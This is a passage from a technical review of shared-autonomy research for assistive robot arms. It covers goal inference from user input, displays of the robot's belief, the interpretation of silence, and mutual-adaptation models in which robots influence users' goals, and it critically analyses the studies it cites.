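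The robot can avoid this inference by having the person select the goal. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), people in a virtual-reality simulation looked at an object and confirmed their choice, and the robot then grasped and placed it. This was much faster than steering with a joystick, and people reported less workload, but they placed objects more accurately with the joystick. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) describes a robot that can take another look, ask the person or commit to an object, and notes that another look cannot reveal a preference the person hasn't expressed.

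### Moving the arm to get clearer inputs

A robot can also try to make the joystick inputs more informative. In the example with A and B, suppose the stick controls either forward or sideways motion, depending on the mode. A full push in forward mode has the same value for both objects and leaves L at zero, while a full push to the right in sideways mode adds 1.41 to L. A robot that starts by switching to sideways mode will learn the goal sooner.

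In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, Gopinath and Argall (2020) had eight people operate a real robot arm. Participants could press a button to have the robot choose the control mode in which their next movements would best help it tell the possible goals apart. With three switches in a headrest, this option significantly reduced the number of button presses. With a joystick, people switched modes less often, but the presses needed to request the robot's choice offset that reduction. Completion times didn't differ significantly. People succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with the option and in 94 of 96 without it.

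Some participants requested a mode and then immediately switched to another without steering. The robot had chosen the mode in which a push would be most informative, but these participants never pushed. Gopinath suggests that participants may not have understood why the robot picked a particular mode, which could explain why only half of them found the system user-friendly.

The 2022 study by Gopinath, Thompson and Argall extended the choice to the robot's position. For every nearby state, the robot calculates the mutual information between the goal and the person's next input, which is the average amount by which that input should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the goal. In the example, the robot starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the person can push left, push right or do nothing, then under the Boltzmann formula the next input should reduce that uncertainty by an average of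 0.21 bits in sideways mode and zero in forward mode.

The person and the robot take turns. If the robot is still uncertain on its turn, it moves to the most informative nearby state, with a small preference for states close to the likely goals. Otherwise it moves towards the goal it has inferred. Nine people steered a simulated robot this way with a sip-and-puff device, which they operated by sucking or blowing on a tube. For comparison, they also used a robot that always moved towards the most probable goal on its turn. The informative moves led to stronger help towards the right goal, fewer mode switches by the person and shorter trials. Some of the reduction in mode switches may have come from the robot changing the mode on its own turn. Participants thought the robot inferred their goal faster with informative moves but helped them reach it better when it always moved towards the most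 probable goal.

*Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) weighs moves that reveal the goal against moves that make progress towards it.

To choose informative moves, the robot still needs a user policy, because it has to predict what the person would do in states it has not yet reached. Gopinath and colleagues assume that the person usually takes the action that minimises distance and mode switches, and occasionally acts at random, whatever help the robot gives. They acknowledge that this policy is only approximate, but argue from their results that it was good enough to find useful states. The study supports this for people with assigned goals who were new to the system. It doesn't show whether the same states remain informative once people have learned to rely on the help. People may learn to do so quickly, because with three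 goals the robot's share of control reached its maximum of 0.8 as soon as its belief in one of them passed 0.4.

If the user policy is wrong, an informative position can make the errors worse. Suppose the robot moves the gripper midway between A and B, so that the two goals lie in opposite directions. Three full pushes toward B now raise the robot's belief in B to 0.998 instead of 0.95, and three light pushes raise it to 0.77 instead of 0.70. But three steps of braking at half strength lower it to 0.05 instead of 0.18, and giving no input still leaves it at 0.50.

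Turn-taking solves part of the problem with silence. At the start of the person's turn, the robot waits as long as necessary for the first command, so the person cannot leave the whole task to it. After that, a pause of about two seconds ends the person's turn, so silence has a fixed meaning that the person knows in advance. However, the person cannot interrupt the robot during its turn, even if it is moving the wrong way.

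## When the robot shows what it has inferred

Most of the users described so far had to guess from the arm's movement which goal the robot had inferred. This is hard when the possible goals are close together. Liu and colleagues paused a simulated reach halfway and asked 20 people which of two neighbouring objects the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they were right in 54% of trials, which is close to chance. They thought the robot had understood them in only 38% of trials.

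A robot can instead display its estimate of the person's goal, for example on a screen that reads "cup 80%, bowl 20%". Seeing this can change what the person's inputs mean. A push towards the bowl is probably a correction, and letting go of the joystick may signal agreement. If there is no screen, a person who lets go may be relying on the robot without knowing what it will do.

### Less steering when the belief is visible

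Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, tested whether showing people what a robot has inferred changes how they steer. In an online study, 25 people watched an animated robot arm start to move among three objects, knowing that their goal was the green square. They then chose whether to guide the arm or let it continue. Everyone saw five layouts twice, once with the robot's belief shown as percentages and once without. They let the arm continue significantly more often when they could see the percentages (t(24) = 4.27, p < 0.005).

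Ten other people used a gamepad to steer a real arm to a green cube in three layouts, each with and without the display. The robot inferred the goal and helped in the same way in both conditions. People gave significantly less input when they could see its belief (t(29) = 2.99, p < 0.005), and they clearly preferred having the display. The test treated the 30 pairs of trials as independent although they came from ten people, so the p-value makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

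Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people with a display are more likely to let go when the robot is right and more likely to intervene when it is wrong. The drop in input is consistent with the first claim, but it can't establish the second because the published results don't separate trials in which the robot guessed wrong from those in which it guessed right.

People may also keep steering after they have seen that the robot has the right goal. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (Brooks and Szafir, 2020), 27 people wearing augmented-reality headsets used a robot arm to grasp objects. One group saw no information about the robot's intentions, another saw a sphere around the inferred goal, and a third saw the sphere and the robot's planned path. The first group gave no input during 33% of the motion, the second during 39%, and the third during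 58%. Only the third group differed significantly from the first, though with about nine people per group, the study could have missed a small effect of the sphere. The results suggest that people often want to know how the robot will reach the goal before they stop steering. If so, people who keep steering don't always think the robot has the wrong goal.

### A user for whom effort depends on the belief

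If a display changes how people steer, the robot needs a different user policy to interpret their inputs. Hoegerman and colleagues keep the Boltzmann form but use a cost, which the person tries to make small, instead of a value. In the notation used here, the cost of input u for a person who wants goal g is

C_g(x, u) = dist(x + u, g) − dist(x, g) + b(g) ‖u‖.

The first two terms give the change in the distance to the goal, which is negative if the input brings the gripper closer. ‖u‖ is the size of the input, which represents the effort it takes. The new factor b(g), the robot's displayed belief in the person's goal, sets how much that effort counts. Effort counts almost fully when b(g) is near 1, so the person has little reason to steer, but it hardly counts when b(g) is near 0, so the person steers readily. The version without a display lacks this factor, so effort always counts fully.

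A step straight towards the goal shortens the distance by ‖u‖ and takes b(g)‖u‖ in effort, so the person gains (1 − b(g))‖u‖. The gain per unit of input is 1 − b(g), which is the robot's doubt that g is the goal. In the version without a display, progress and effort cancel, so steering is never better than doing nothing.

A small example shows how this affects silence. The gripper is on a straight line between A and B, more than one step from either. The robot displays a belief of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and β is 2. The person can stay silent, move one step towards A or move one step towards B. The costs of these actions are 0, −0.2 and 1.8 if the person wants A, and 0, 1.2 and −0.8 if they want B.

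The Boltzmann formula turns each cost C into exp(−2C) and then divides by the sum over the three actions. For A the sum is 1 + 1.49 + 0.03 = 2.52, so a person who wants A stays silent with probability 1/2.52, or 0.397. For B it is 1 + 0.09 + 4.95 = 6.04, which makes the probability of silence 0.165. After one silent step, Bayes' rule gives

0.8 × 0.397 / (0.8 × 0.397 + 0.2 × 0.165) = 0.91.

Silence supports A because a person who wanted B would probably have objected.

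| Action | Probability if the person wants A | Probability if the person wants B | New belief in A | New belief in A without dividing by the sums |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay silent | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| One step towards A | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One step towards B | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The last column shows what happens if the robot leaves out the division. C is 0 for silence whichever object the person wants, so exp(−2C) is 1 for both and the belief stays at 0.8. Silence changes the belief only when the robot divides by the sums, which take into account what else the person could have done.

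Hoegerman and colleagues first write the formula with its normalising term, but they note that this term is intractable when inputs are continuous and leave it out, updating the belief by multiplying it by exp(−βC) alone. In their equations, giving no input therefore never changes the belief, even though their introduction describes a robot that confirms its prediction when the person lets go.

Silence instead gives the robot more control of the arm. The robot's share of control, α, rises by a fixed amount at every time step without input until it reaches a maximum, and falls towards a minimum at every step with input. When the person lets go, the robot therefore acts more on its belief, but the belief gets no stronger. As in Aronson and Short's analysis, the robot's command points towards the belief-weighted average of the goals, so if the person lets go when the belief in A is 0.8, the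 gripper stops four-fifths of the way from B to A. With normalised likelihoods, three silent steps would raise that belief to 0.91, 0.97 and then 0.99, and the gripper would end up almost exactly at A.

Leaving out the division also affects how the robot interprets steering. Since the model now penalises effort more under the goal the robot favours, any input counts to some extent against that goal. This helps with corrections, since one step towards B lowers the belief in A to 0.02, compared with 0.07 under the version without a display. But suppose A and B are a fork and a spoon, both far away and only 20 degrees apart. One step straight at the fork then lowers the belief in the fork from 0.8 to 0.58, because the extra effort penalty outweighs the small difference in direction. With the division restored and the same three actions, the belief would fall only to 0.79. A person who has seen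 the right goal on the screen but keeps steering because they don't trust the path could therefore lower the robot's belief in the correct goal.

A robot can compute an approximate normalising term quickly. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) divided the likelihood of an input by that of the best input for the same goal. Their robot could compute this in closed form a thousand times a second. In the example with A and B, this shortcut would raise the belief after one silent step to 0.93, close to the exact answer.

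### Testing the altered model

Hoegerman and colleagues then compared their method with two others in a second in-person study. Twelve people used a gamepad to fetch and return a salt or pepper shaker, bring a can to a mug and return it, and place a spoon or fork beside a plate. They did each task three times, with the methods in random order. One method inferred the goal in the usual way and displayed nothing. Another used the same inference but displayed the belief. The researchers' own method displayed the belief and used the altered cost and the new rule for α.

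The robot checked every 0.02 seconds whether the person was pressing the joystick. In all three tasks, people gave significantly less input with the full method (t(11) = 4.11, 5.81 and 9.64). They also rated it higher for control, assistance, prediction and adaptation. The display alone did worse than the first in-person study might have suggested. Participants tended not to like it in this more cluttered setting, where the robot still had trouble inferring their goals.

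These results are good evidence that the method as a whole reduces steering. They are weaker evidence for the altered cost, since the method also hands over control faster when people let go, which would reduce input even if the user model were wrong. A fourth condition with the new rule for α but the old cost would have separated the two effects. The paper also doesn't specify which of the other two methods each t-value refers to.

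### Showing one goal or the whole belief

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes a study that varied only the display and kept inference and blending the same. Twenty-five people put groceries on shelves and sorted recycling from a cluttered table. They worked by direct teleoperation, with assistance but no display, and with assistance and four kinds of display. The simple visual display drew a box around the most likely object, and the detailed one drew boxes around all the candidates and gave a confidence score for each. One spoken display named the most likely object whenever it changed, and the other read out every candidate with a confidence above 40%.

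The researchers measured alignment, the share of time in which the robot's predicted goal matched the assigned one. All four displays improved alignment in both tasks and reduced corrections, counted as switches in the predicted goal. The displays did not differ significantly on either measure. Because the robot processed inputs the same way throughout, the improvement must have come from how people steered. They seem to have given inputs that were easier to interpret with the ordinary user model, even though that model had no term for the display.

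Showing the robot's whole belief brought no consistent benefit over showing one goal. In the simpler shelving task, 52% of participants liked the detailed visual display best and 24% preferred the simple one. In the sorting task, 48% preferred the simple display and 16% the detailed one. One participant said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Trust rose significantly only when people used the simple visual display for sorting, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale.

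This matters because the altered cost assumes that people adjust their effort to the exact value of b(g). Someone who looks only at the box knows which goal has the highest probability but may not know whether that probability is 0.5 or 0.95. A model with two levels of effort, one for a right guess and one for a wrong guess, might fit this person better than a continuous scale.

### Signalling through the arm's response

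A robot can also show its intention through the way it responds to the controls, so that people don't have to look at a screen. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, the arm feels sluggish or agile depending on where the person steers. The strength of the effect in a direction u is

d(u) = d₁ ± d₂ (u · v),

where v is the direction the robot favours, and both u and v have length one. While confidence is low, the sign is negative and d sets the damping, which resists motion. If d₁ is 2 and d₂ is 1, the damping is 1 along the robot's favoured direction and 3 in the opposite direction. The difference grows with confidence. Above a threshold, the sign becomes positive and d sets a stiffness that actively pulls the arm along, more strongly when the person steers the robot's way.

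Twelve people tried to grasp one of three pieces of stationery with no help, with ordinary shared autonomy, and with the guidance field added. They used both a joystick and a haptic device. In some trials, they kept one goal. In others, a sound signaled them to switch goals, such as from A to C, when the arm crossed an invisible line. In a third set, they went back and forth between goals, such as from A to B and back to A.

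The researchers measured disagreement as one minus the average cosine similarity between the person's command and the robot's. Ordinary assistance did not noticeably reduce disagreement compared with no help, and it increased disagreement in the back-and-forth trials. With the guidance field, disagreement fell significantly, especially when goals changed. People also finished sooner, and ten of the twelve liked this system best.

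The field gives information and applies a force at the same time, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from people understanding the robot. The field also steered the arm away from awkward joint positions, which may have saved time. Inference could also become circular: if people push where the arm moves easily, the robot will count those pushes as evidence for the goal it already favoured. This is because its likelihood depends only on how well the person's commands match the motion towards each goal. The experiment was unlikely to reveal this problem, since a sound signalled when to change goals and people had to grasp the assigned object to finish.

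### When silence is not agreement

The main objection to treating silence as evidence is that people may be silent because they aren't looking or trust the robot too much. In the example with A and B, if a person wants B but is looking at their phone, the robot's belief in A rises to 0.99 within three steps. If the robot then takes full control, it will move to the wrong object.

Mullen and colleagues had ten participants help a robot arm with tasks such as placing a cup on a shelf while also playing a game on a screen that faced another way. An augmented-reality display of the robot's belief did not significantly reduce the time participants spent steering compared with a display on the game's screen. Adding a wristband that squeezed and vibrated when the robot needed guidance did reduce it. Some participants found the headset uncomfortable, which may have made the augmented-reality display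 less effective. But a display can't make a person's lack of input informative if they aren't looking at it.

Hoegerman and colleagues reply that people intervene when they can see that the robot has guessed wrong. Their own results don't show this directly, but a study of 60 people supervising a robot offers some support. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had each person watch a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and push the arm when they thought it needed correcting. The robot's planned motion would succeed in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the others.

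Participants missed 2.8% of the competent robot's failures and 11.3% of the incompetent robot's. They also corrected some motions that would have succeeded, 9.8% of them for the competent robot and 2.0% for the incompetent one. So people who are watching do object to most errors. Over-trust would produce the opposite pattern, and Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a good robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. However, these participants thought they would earn more if the robot succeeded, so they had a strong reason to pay attention. Making the robot's motion more legible did not significantly improve their accuracy, but with only ten people per condition, the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

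How reliably silence signals endorsement also depends on how often the robot is right. Wang and colleagues report that 7.1% of the competent robot's uncorrected trials were failures, against 4.1% for the incompetent robot, and warn against interpreting silence towards a competent robot as endorsement. Those figures are hard to reconcile with their other results. The incompetent robot had 48 planned failures in 64 trials. If people missed 11.3% of these and left nearly all of the 16 good motions alone, about 5 of 21 uncorrected trials, or roughly a quarter, were failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the competent robot, which would make silence a much more reliable sign of endorsement when the robot is usually right.

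Corrections are noisy as well. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned, and tended to intervene when its progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. If people wait for a stall before intervening, the lack of a correction during a smooth reach may mean only that the arm is still making progress.

Adding inattention to the user model is one way to deal with the objection. Suppose the person in the example watches the screen half the time and is always silent when looking away. The probability of silence is then 0.70 if they want A and 0.58 if they want B, and one silent step raises the belief in A from 0.8 to 0.83 instead of 0.91. Further silent steps should count for even less, since someone who is looking away will probably still be doing so a fraction of a second later.

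Related methods for robots that learn from interventions already model when people step in. *MILE* (2025) uses such a model to learn from periods without intervention, whereas the earlier methods it discusses treat the robot's actions in those periods as correct examples. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) treats the lack of intervention only as a constraint, which several behaviours may satisfy.

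The robot can also check whether the person is paying attention. In the study by Mullen and colleagues, participants responded by steering whenever the wristband signalled that the robot needed guidance. If a robot gave such a signal while displaying its best guess, and people knew that letting go meant "yes", letting go would be stronger evidence of agreement than it is during an ordinary reach. Because the signal interrupts the person, a robot would have reason to use it mainly when the likely goals require very different motions, which is when the wristband gave its alerts.

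## Users who take up the robot's goal: the bounded-memory model

A person who lets the arm carry on may agree with the robot's guess or may just be going along with it. Someone who wants the cup and sees the arm heading for the bowl might settle for the bowl. Most methods described so far can't represent this, because they treat the person's goal as independent of what the robot does. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) models users who sometimes take up the robot's goal, and presents a robot that tries to get them to do so.

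Nikolaidis and colleagues argue that users can choose badly. A person may steer towards a grasp from which the object will slip, or stack a heavy item on a fragile one, and a robot that only helps people reach their chosen goal will help them make these mistakes. If the robot has identified a better option, they want it to guide willing users there but give way to unwilling ones, because people may stop trusting and using a robot that overrides them.

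### How a user changes goals in the model

Suppose a table has one bottle on the left and one on the right. A person wants the left bottle at first, but the robot has a reason to prefer the right one. The bounded-memory adaptation model, which Nikolaidis and others first developed for a person and a robot carrying a table together, describes in two steps what the person does next.

In the first step, the person works out which goal the robot is pursuing. They remember only its last k motions, which is the "bounded memory" of the name. Let π_r(a | x) be the probability that a robot heading for goal r makes motion a in state x. The person then attributes goal r to the robot with probability

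P(r | last k motions) ∝ π_r(a₁ | x₁) × … × π_r(a_k | x_k).

If k is 1 and the arm has just moved right, the person concludes that the robot's goal is the right bottle. If the arm has just moved straight ahead, which fits both bottles equally well, the person assigns each a probability of 0.5.

In the second step, the person either adopts that goal or keeps their own. The probability of adopting it is their adaptability, α. (Earlier sections used α for the robot's share of control. Here it always means adaptability.) If the person's goal is g and they attribute a different goal r to the robot, their next goal g′ follows the rule

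P(g′ | α, g, r) = α if g′ = r, 1 − α if g′ = g, and 0 otherwise.

If r and g are the same, the person keeps that goal. Someone with α = 0 never switches to the robot's goal, and someone with α = 1 always switches as soon as they recognise it. To predict the next goal, the robot averages this rule over the goals the person might attribute to it. After a step straight ahead, the probability of a switch is therefore only α/2.

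### Inferring the goal and the adaptability together

The robot knows neither the person's goal nor their adaptability, so it keeps a joint belief b(α, g) over every combination of the two. After each input u, the new belief is

new b(α, g′) ∝ p(u | x, g′) × Σ_g P(g′ | α, g, last k motions) × b(α, g).

The sum predicts how the robot's motion may have changed the person's goal. The factor in front is the same user policy as before, which updates that prediction using what the person did. Javdani and colleagues left the arm's motion out of the belief, but this model includes it as a possible cause of the person's next goal.

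The update is easiest to follow if the robot can observe the person's goal directly. Suppose α can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, all equally likely at first, and the arm moves right while the person wants the left bottle. If the person switches to the right bottle, the robot multiplies the probability of each α by that α. If they don't, it multiplies each probability by 1 − α. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

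| Adaptability α | At the start | After one switch | After one refusal | After two refusals |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Expected α | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

A single response can change the expected α a lot, but the change is smaller with a real joystick, because people overshoot and push in the wrong direction. If someone who wants the left bottle pushes left with probability 0.8, and someone who wants the right one does so with probability 0.2, then one leftward push lowers the expected α only to 0.35. The robot also still assigns a probability of 0.2 to the person having switched.

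The starting belief is a design choice. Nikolaidis and colleagues gave all five values equal weight. *Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction* (2019) reuses the model for robots that people control through a web page, but starts by assuming that the user is fully adaptable. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues estimated the starting belief from data by dividing the number of times each person switched by the number of times they had disagreed with the robot.

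### Why the robot insists only briefly

In this model, the robot alone moves the arm and uses the joystick inputs only as evidence. A robot rewarded just for reaching the better bottle would therefore ignore the person. When two partners carry a table, by contrast, the table stops if they push against each other, so the robot has to take a stubborn partner into account to finish. For the joystick-controlled arm, Nikolaidis and colleagues had to add a penalty for disagreement to give the robot a reason to yield.

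The robot earns 11 points for reaching the bottle it prefers and 10 for reaching the other. At every step before that, it receives

−0.32 × (the probability that the person attributes to it a goal other than their own).

A step to the right subtracts the full 0.32 points if the person wants the left bottle, and a step straight ahead subtracts half as much.

For a rough calculation, suppose the robot will reach the right bottle only if the person switches. Insisting for one step loses 0.32 points and a switch gains one point, so insisting is worthwhile only if the expected α is above 0.32. The expected α starts at 0.5, so the first step gains 0.18 points on average. After one refusal it falls to 0.25, and another step would lose 0.07 points on average, so the robot should insist once and give in if the person refuses.

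The real robot, however, can keep going even if the person doesn't switch. It loses 0.96 points over three steps of open disagreement, slightly less than the one point it gains, and 1.28 points over four. So once the right bottle is close enough, the robot can do better by ignoring a stubborn person than by turning back. In simulations, some users with α = 0 ended up at the robot's bottle. They had pushed forward at first, and by the time the robot recognised them as stubborn, it was already near its own goal.

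To balance all this, the robot has to plan several steps ahead without knowing the person's goal or adaptability. Nikolaidis and colleagues model this as a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a type of partially observable Markov decision process that separates what the robot can see (the arm's position and recent motions) from what it can't. With three possible motions, two goals and five values of α, their problem had 520 states, few enough for a standard approximate solver.

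Unlike hindsight optimisation, this planning method gives the robot a reason to move in order to learn about the user. In Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a summary of this line of work, the robot starts by moving straight ahead to see whether the person follows it or keeps pushing left. This keeps both bottles within reach but provides only weak evidence. If the person sticks to the left bottle, the expected α falls only to 0.42, because they may not have realised that the robot's goal was the other bottle.

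The robot's behaviour depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Nikolaidis (2017), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, varied the penalty in simulation. With a penalty below 0.32, the robot always went to its own bottle, whatever the user did. At 0.45 or more, it nearly always complied. The value used in the experiment was therefore at the edge of the range in which the user's actions affect the robot's behaviour at all. Nikolaidis suggests letting the penalty vary during the task, or estimating the person's trust directly instead of using disagreement as a stand-in for it.

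### An experiment with two bottles

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the robot by asking 51 people to use a joystick-controlled arm to clear two bottles off a table, one on the left and one placed symmetrically on the right. After two practice sessions, each person said which bottle they wanted the robot to take first, and the researchers set the other bottle as the robot's preferred goal. Each person then did the task three times with one of three robots. The fixed robot always went to its own bottle. The one-way robot inferred the person's goal and helped with it, much as in hindsight optimisation. The mutual-adaptation robot used the full model, with k = 1.

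With the mutual-adaptation robot, 9 of 16 people steered towards the robot's bottle in the last trial, and 12 did so in at least one of the three trials. With the one-way robot, 15 of 17 kept to their own bottle throughout. Only one of the people who changed gave a reason unrelated to the robot. Since the groups differed only in the robot's behaviour, this is good evidence that the robot caused most of the changes.

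Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 with the mutual-adaptation robot, significantly higher than with the fixed robot (p = 0.010). People also rated their collaboration with it more highly (p = 0.017). The one-way robot received the highest trust ratings, but its ratings didn't differ significantly from the mutual-adaptation robot's on either measure. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate loss of trust.

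The groups received different instructions, which weakens the comparison with the fixed robot. The researchers told people in the one-way and mutual-adaptation groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They didn't tell the fixed robot's group, although that robot ignored its users the most, so some of that group's distrust may have come from surprise. The warning doesn't explain why people in the mutual-adaptation group switched bottles, because the one-way group also heard it and mostly kept to their choice.

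The fixed robot performed best, the mutual-adaptation robot came second and the one-way robot came last, with significant differences between all three. But the researchers scored a trial as 11 if the arm reached the robot's bottle and 10 if it reached the person's, so "better performance" means only that people more often got the bottle they had not chosen. The summary by Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledges that the fixed robot scores highest by definition. Nothing was wrong with either bottle, and the setup represented cases where one bottle is too heavy or the robot might drop it.

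The bottles were also nearly interchangeable for the participants, who had to remove both and could choose only the order. Switching meant giving up very little, so the 9 out of 16 may reflect weak preferences more than a readiness to give up something they wanted. The model can't separate the two, because its rule for switching has no term for how strongly a person prefers their own goal.

### What the model leaves fixed

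The bounded-memory model drops one of the three claims in the stationarity assumption, that the goal stays the same throughout the task. It keeps the other two, so a person who wants the left bottle steers towards it in the same way whether or not the robot is helping. The model covers changes of goal, but not under-steering or exaggeration.

This can lead the robot to infer a change of goal where there was none. Suppose the robot is certain that the person wants the left bottle, and the arm starts moving right. The person still wants the left bottle but pushes only forward, expecting the robot to handle the sideways motion. A forward push fits both goals equally well, so it provides no evidence for either, but the robot still predicts that the person may have switched. Its belief in the right bottle rises from 0 to 0.50 after one step, 0.63 after two and 0.69 after three. The robot increasingly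 treats the person's failure to object as agreement, even though they may just be waiting for help.

Adaptability is also fixed in the model, at least during a task. Nikolaidis describes this as an assumption in the thesis, where online experiments with a simulated partner suggest that adaptability isn't a stable trait. In one experiment, 58 people first carried a table with a robot and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% did so again in the hallway, but only half of those who had given in with the table gave in again. Behaviour in the first task explained about 12% of the variation in the second.

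People's comments help to explain this. Those who had insisted had seen the robot give way, and many expected it to do so again. One wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." This person refused partly because they expected the robot to change. To account for this, a model would need to represent how people change their strategy from one task to the next.

The length of the memory, k, also matters. In a pilot with the table and k = 1, the person and the robot sometimes kept swapping directions, like two pedestrians trying to get past each other. When the person returned to their original direction just after the robot had adopted it, the robot wrongly inferred that they were following its lead. This happened in 23% of the samples. A memory of three steps corrected the mistake, but the number of states grows exponentially with k. One step was enough for the bottles,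 because most people who switched were reacting to the robot's latest motion.

The transition rule also lets a person change goals only by adopting the one they attribute to the robot. The probability of switching to any other goal is zero. If the arm is heading left with the person's approval and they then remember that they need the bottle on the right, the robot can interpret their new inputs only as errors or as evidence that they wanted that bottle all along.

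*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) studies spontaneous changes of goal, using a task in which a person and a robot take turns cooking one of up to 30 recipes. The robot tracks which of the person's past actions could belong to the same recipe. When no recipe fits, as when someone making a salad reaches for the chocolate, it infers that the goal has changed and looks for earlier steps that may still be useful. The robot also does the jobs that many recipes share, which leaves the person with steps that reveal more about their goal. Ghose and colleagues object that methods for influencing people's goals assume people are uncertain and receptive, and that these methods are impractical with people who know what they want. The bounded-memory robot partly meets this objection, since it estimates how receptive the person is and usually gives in to those who refuse.

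*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) also describes robots that use influence to find out a person's goal rather than replace it. The robots steer people into situations where their actions show what they want.

### Whether an adopted goal is what the user wants

Once a person has switched and is pushing towards the right-hand bottle, the robot's belief that this is their goal correctly predicts what they will do next. But the person may not want that bottle, and may be steering towards it only because the robot made the left-hand one hard to reach.

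The follow-up study with a talking robot suggests that people often give in without being convinced. In this online experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues, 151 people carried a table with a robot that preferred to turn it the other way. When the robot only moved, 60% of people adapted to it. When it could also say, "I think I know the best way of doing the task," 79% did, though the difference was not statistically significant. When it could instead give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone adapted, even though the command gave no reason to think that clockwise was better. Many people doubted the robot's claim to know the best way. One thought that the robot might have known a better way, or that someone might have programmed it to oppose them.

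A user's switch to the robot's goal is therefore weak evidence of a preference when the robot has been pushing for that goal. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) defines an influential robot as one that increases its own reward while getting the person to act differently than they otherwise would. The mutual-adaptation robot fits this definition, which doesn't require the person to benefit.

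Current systems that let the goal change over time also leave open which goal the robot should serve. Fu and colleagues index the goal by time and have the robot infer the person's "true goal" at each moment. If the robot's own motion produced the current goal, inferring it accurately doesn't show whether the robot should serve it or the earlier one.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem for AI systems in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. If the designer judges the outcome by what the person wants at the end, the robot succeeds whenever it changes the person's mind, since the person gets the bottle they now want. If the designer judges it by what the person wanted at the start, the robot has to hold people to choices they may have good reasons to drop. A designer can also declare one set of preferences correct. This is closest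 to what Nikolaidis and colleagues did, because their robot earns the extra point for the right bottle whatever the person wants. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find flaws in all of them.

One of the eight is useful for the case of the failing grasp. It allows a system to influence a person only if the result is at least as good as having no system, according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Someone steering towards an unstable grasp wants to lift the bottle both before and after the robot redirects them, and only their way of lifting it changes. Leading them to a firmer grasp therefore passes this test, provided that the robot is right about the grasp.

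Sending a person to a different bottle usually fails the test because, judged by their first choice, they would have been better off steering alone. It passes only if they don't mind which bottle they get. The person may also know something the robot doesn't, such as which bottle holds their medicine. The argument from failing grasps is therefore convincing for grasps, but not for the choice between bottles, which is what the experiment tested.

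Researchers could test whether people endorse an adopted goal by having them steer without assistance after a few trials with the mutual-adaptation robot. Those who had come to prefer the robot's bottle would still choose it. The published experiment didn't include this step. But even with the robot still pushing toward its bottle, at least 3 of the 12 people who had gone there in some trial had returned to their own by the last one.

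## Robots that model a learning or strategic user

The bounded-memory model lets the user's goal change but assumes a person with a given goal always steers the same way. Three other approaches let the steering change too. In the first, the robot refits the user policy p(u | x, g) to recordings of people steering with its help. In the second, it learns how a person's strategy changes from one interaction to the next. In the third, the designer works out how people would steer if they expected the robot's help and wanted to save effort.

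| Approach | What changes | What stays fixed | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitting to assisted use | The policy, whenever the robot retrains | The policy between retrainings | Recordings of people steering with help |
| Learning how strategies change | The strategy, and sometimes the rule behind its changes | The strategy during one interaction | Thousands of interactions, each with a score |
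| Treating the user as a player | How many steps the person reasons ahead about the robot | How the person weighs error against effort | A model of the machine and of the person's costs |

### Refitting the policy

The 2016 proposal by Javdani and colleagues starts from a model of unassisted steering. In each round, the robot looks for policies that match the average behaviour in its recordings and picks the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unassisted model. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The designer chooses which features of behaviour to match. These can include the robot's recent motions, so the new policy can depend on the robot's help.

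Suppose a person who wants the cup, without help, pushes towards it 80% of the time, pushes away from it 10% of the time and gives no input 10% of the time. With help, they give no input 60% of the time when the arm has just moved towards the cup. If this is the only feature to match, the new policy sets the probability of no input after such a motion to 60% and reduces the other two in proportion, to 36% and 4%. A person who wants the bowl still gives no input 10% of the time after the same motion. If the two goals start out equally likely, one step without input after that motion raises the probability of the cup from 0.5 to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. Under the unassisted model, it would stay at 0.5.

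Javdani and colleagues wanted this model mainly for planning, so that the robot could penalize actions that make people waste effort fighting it.

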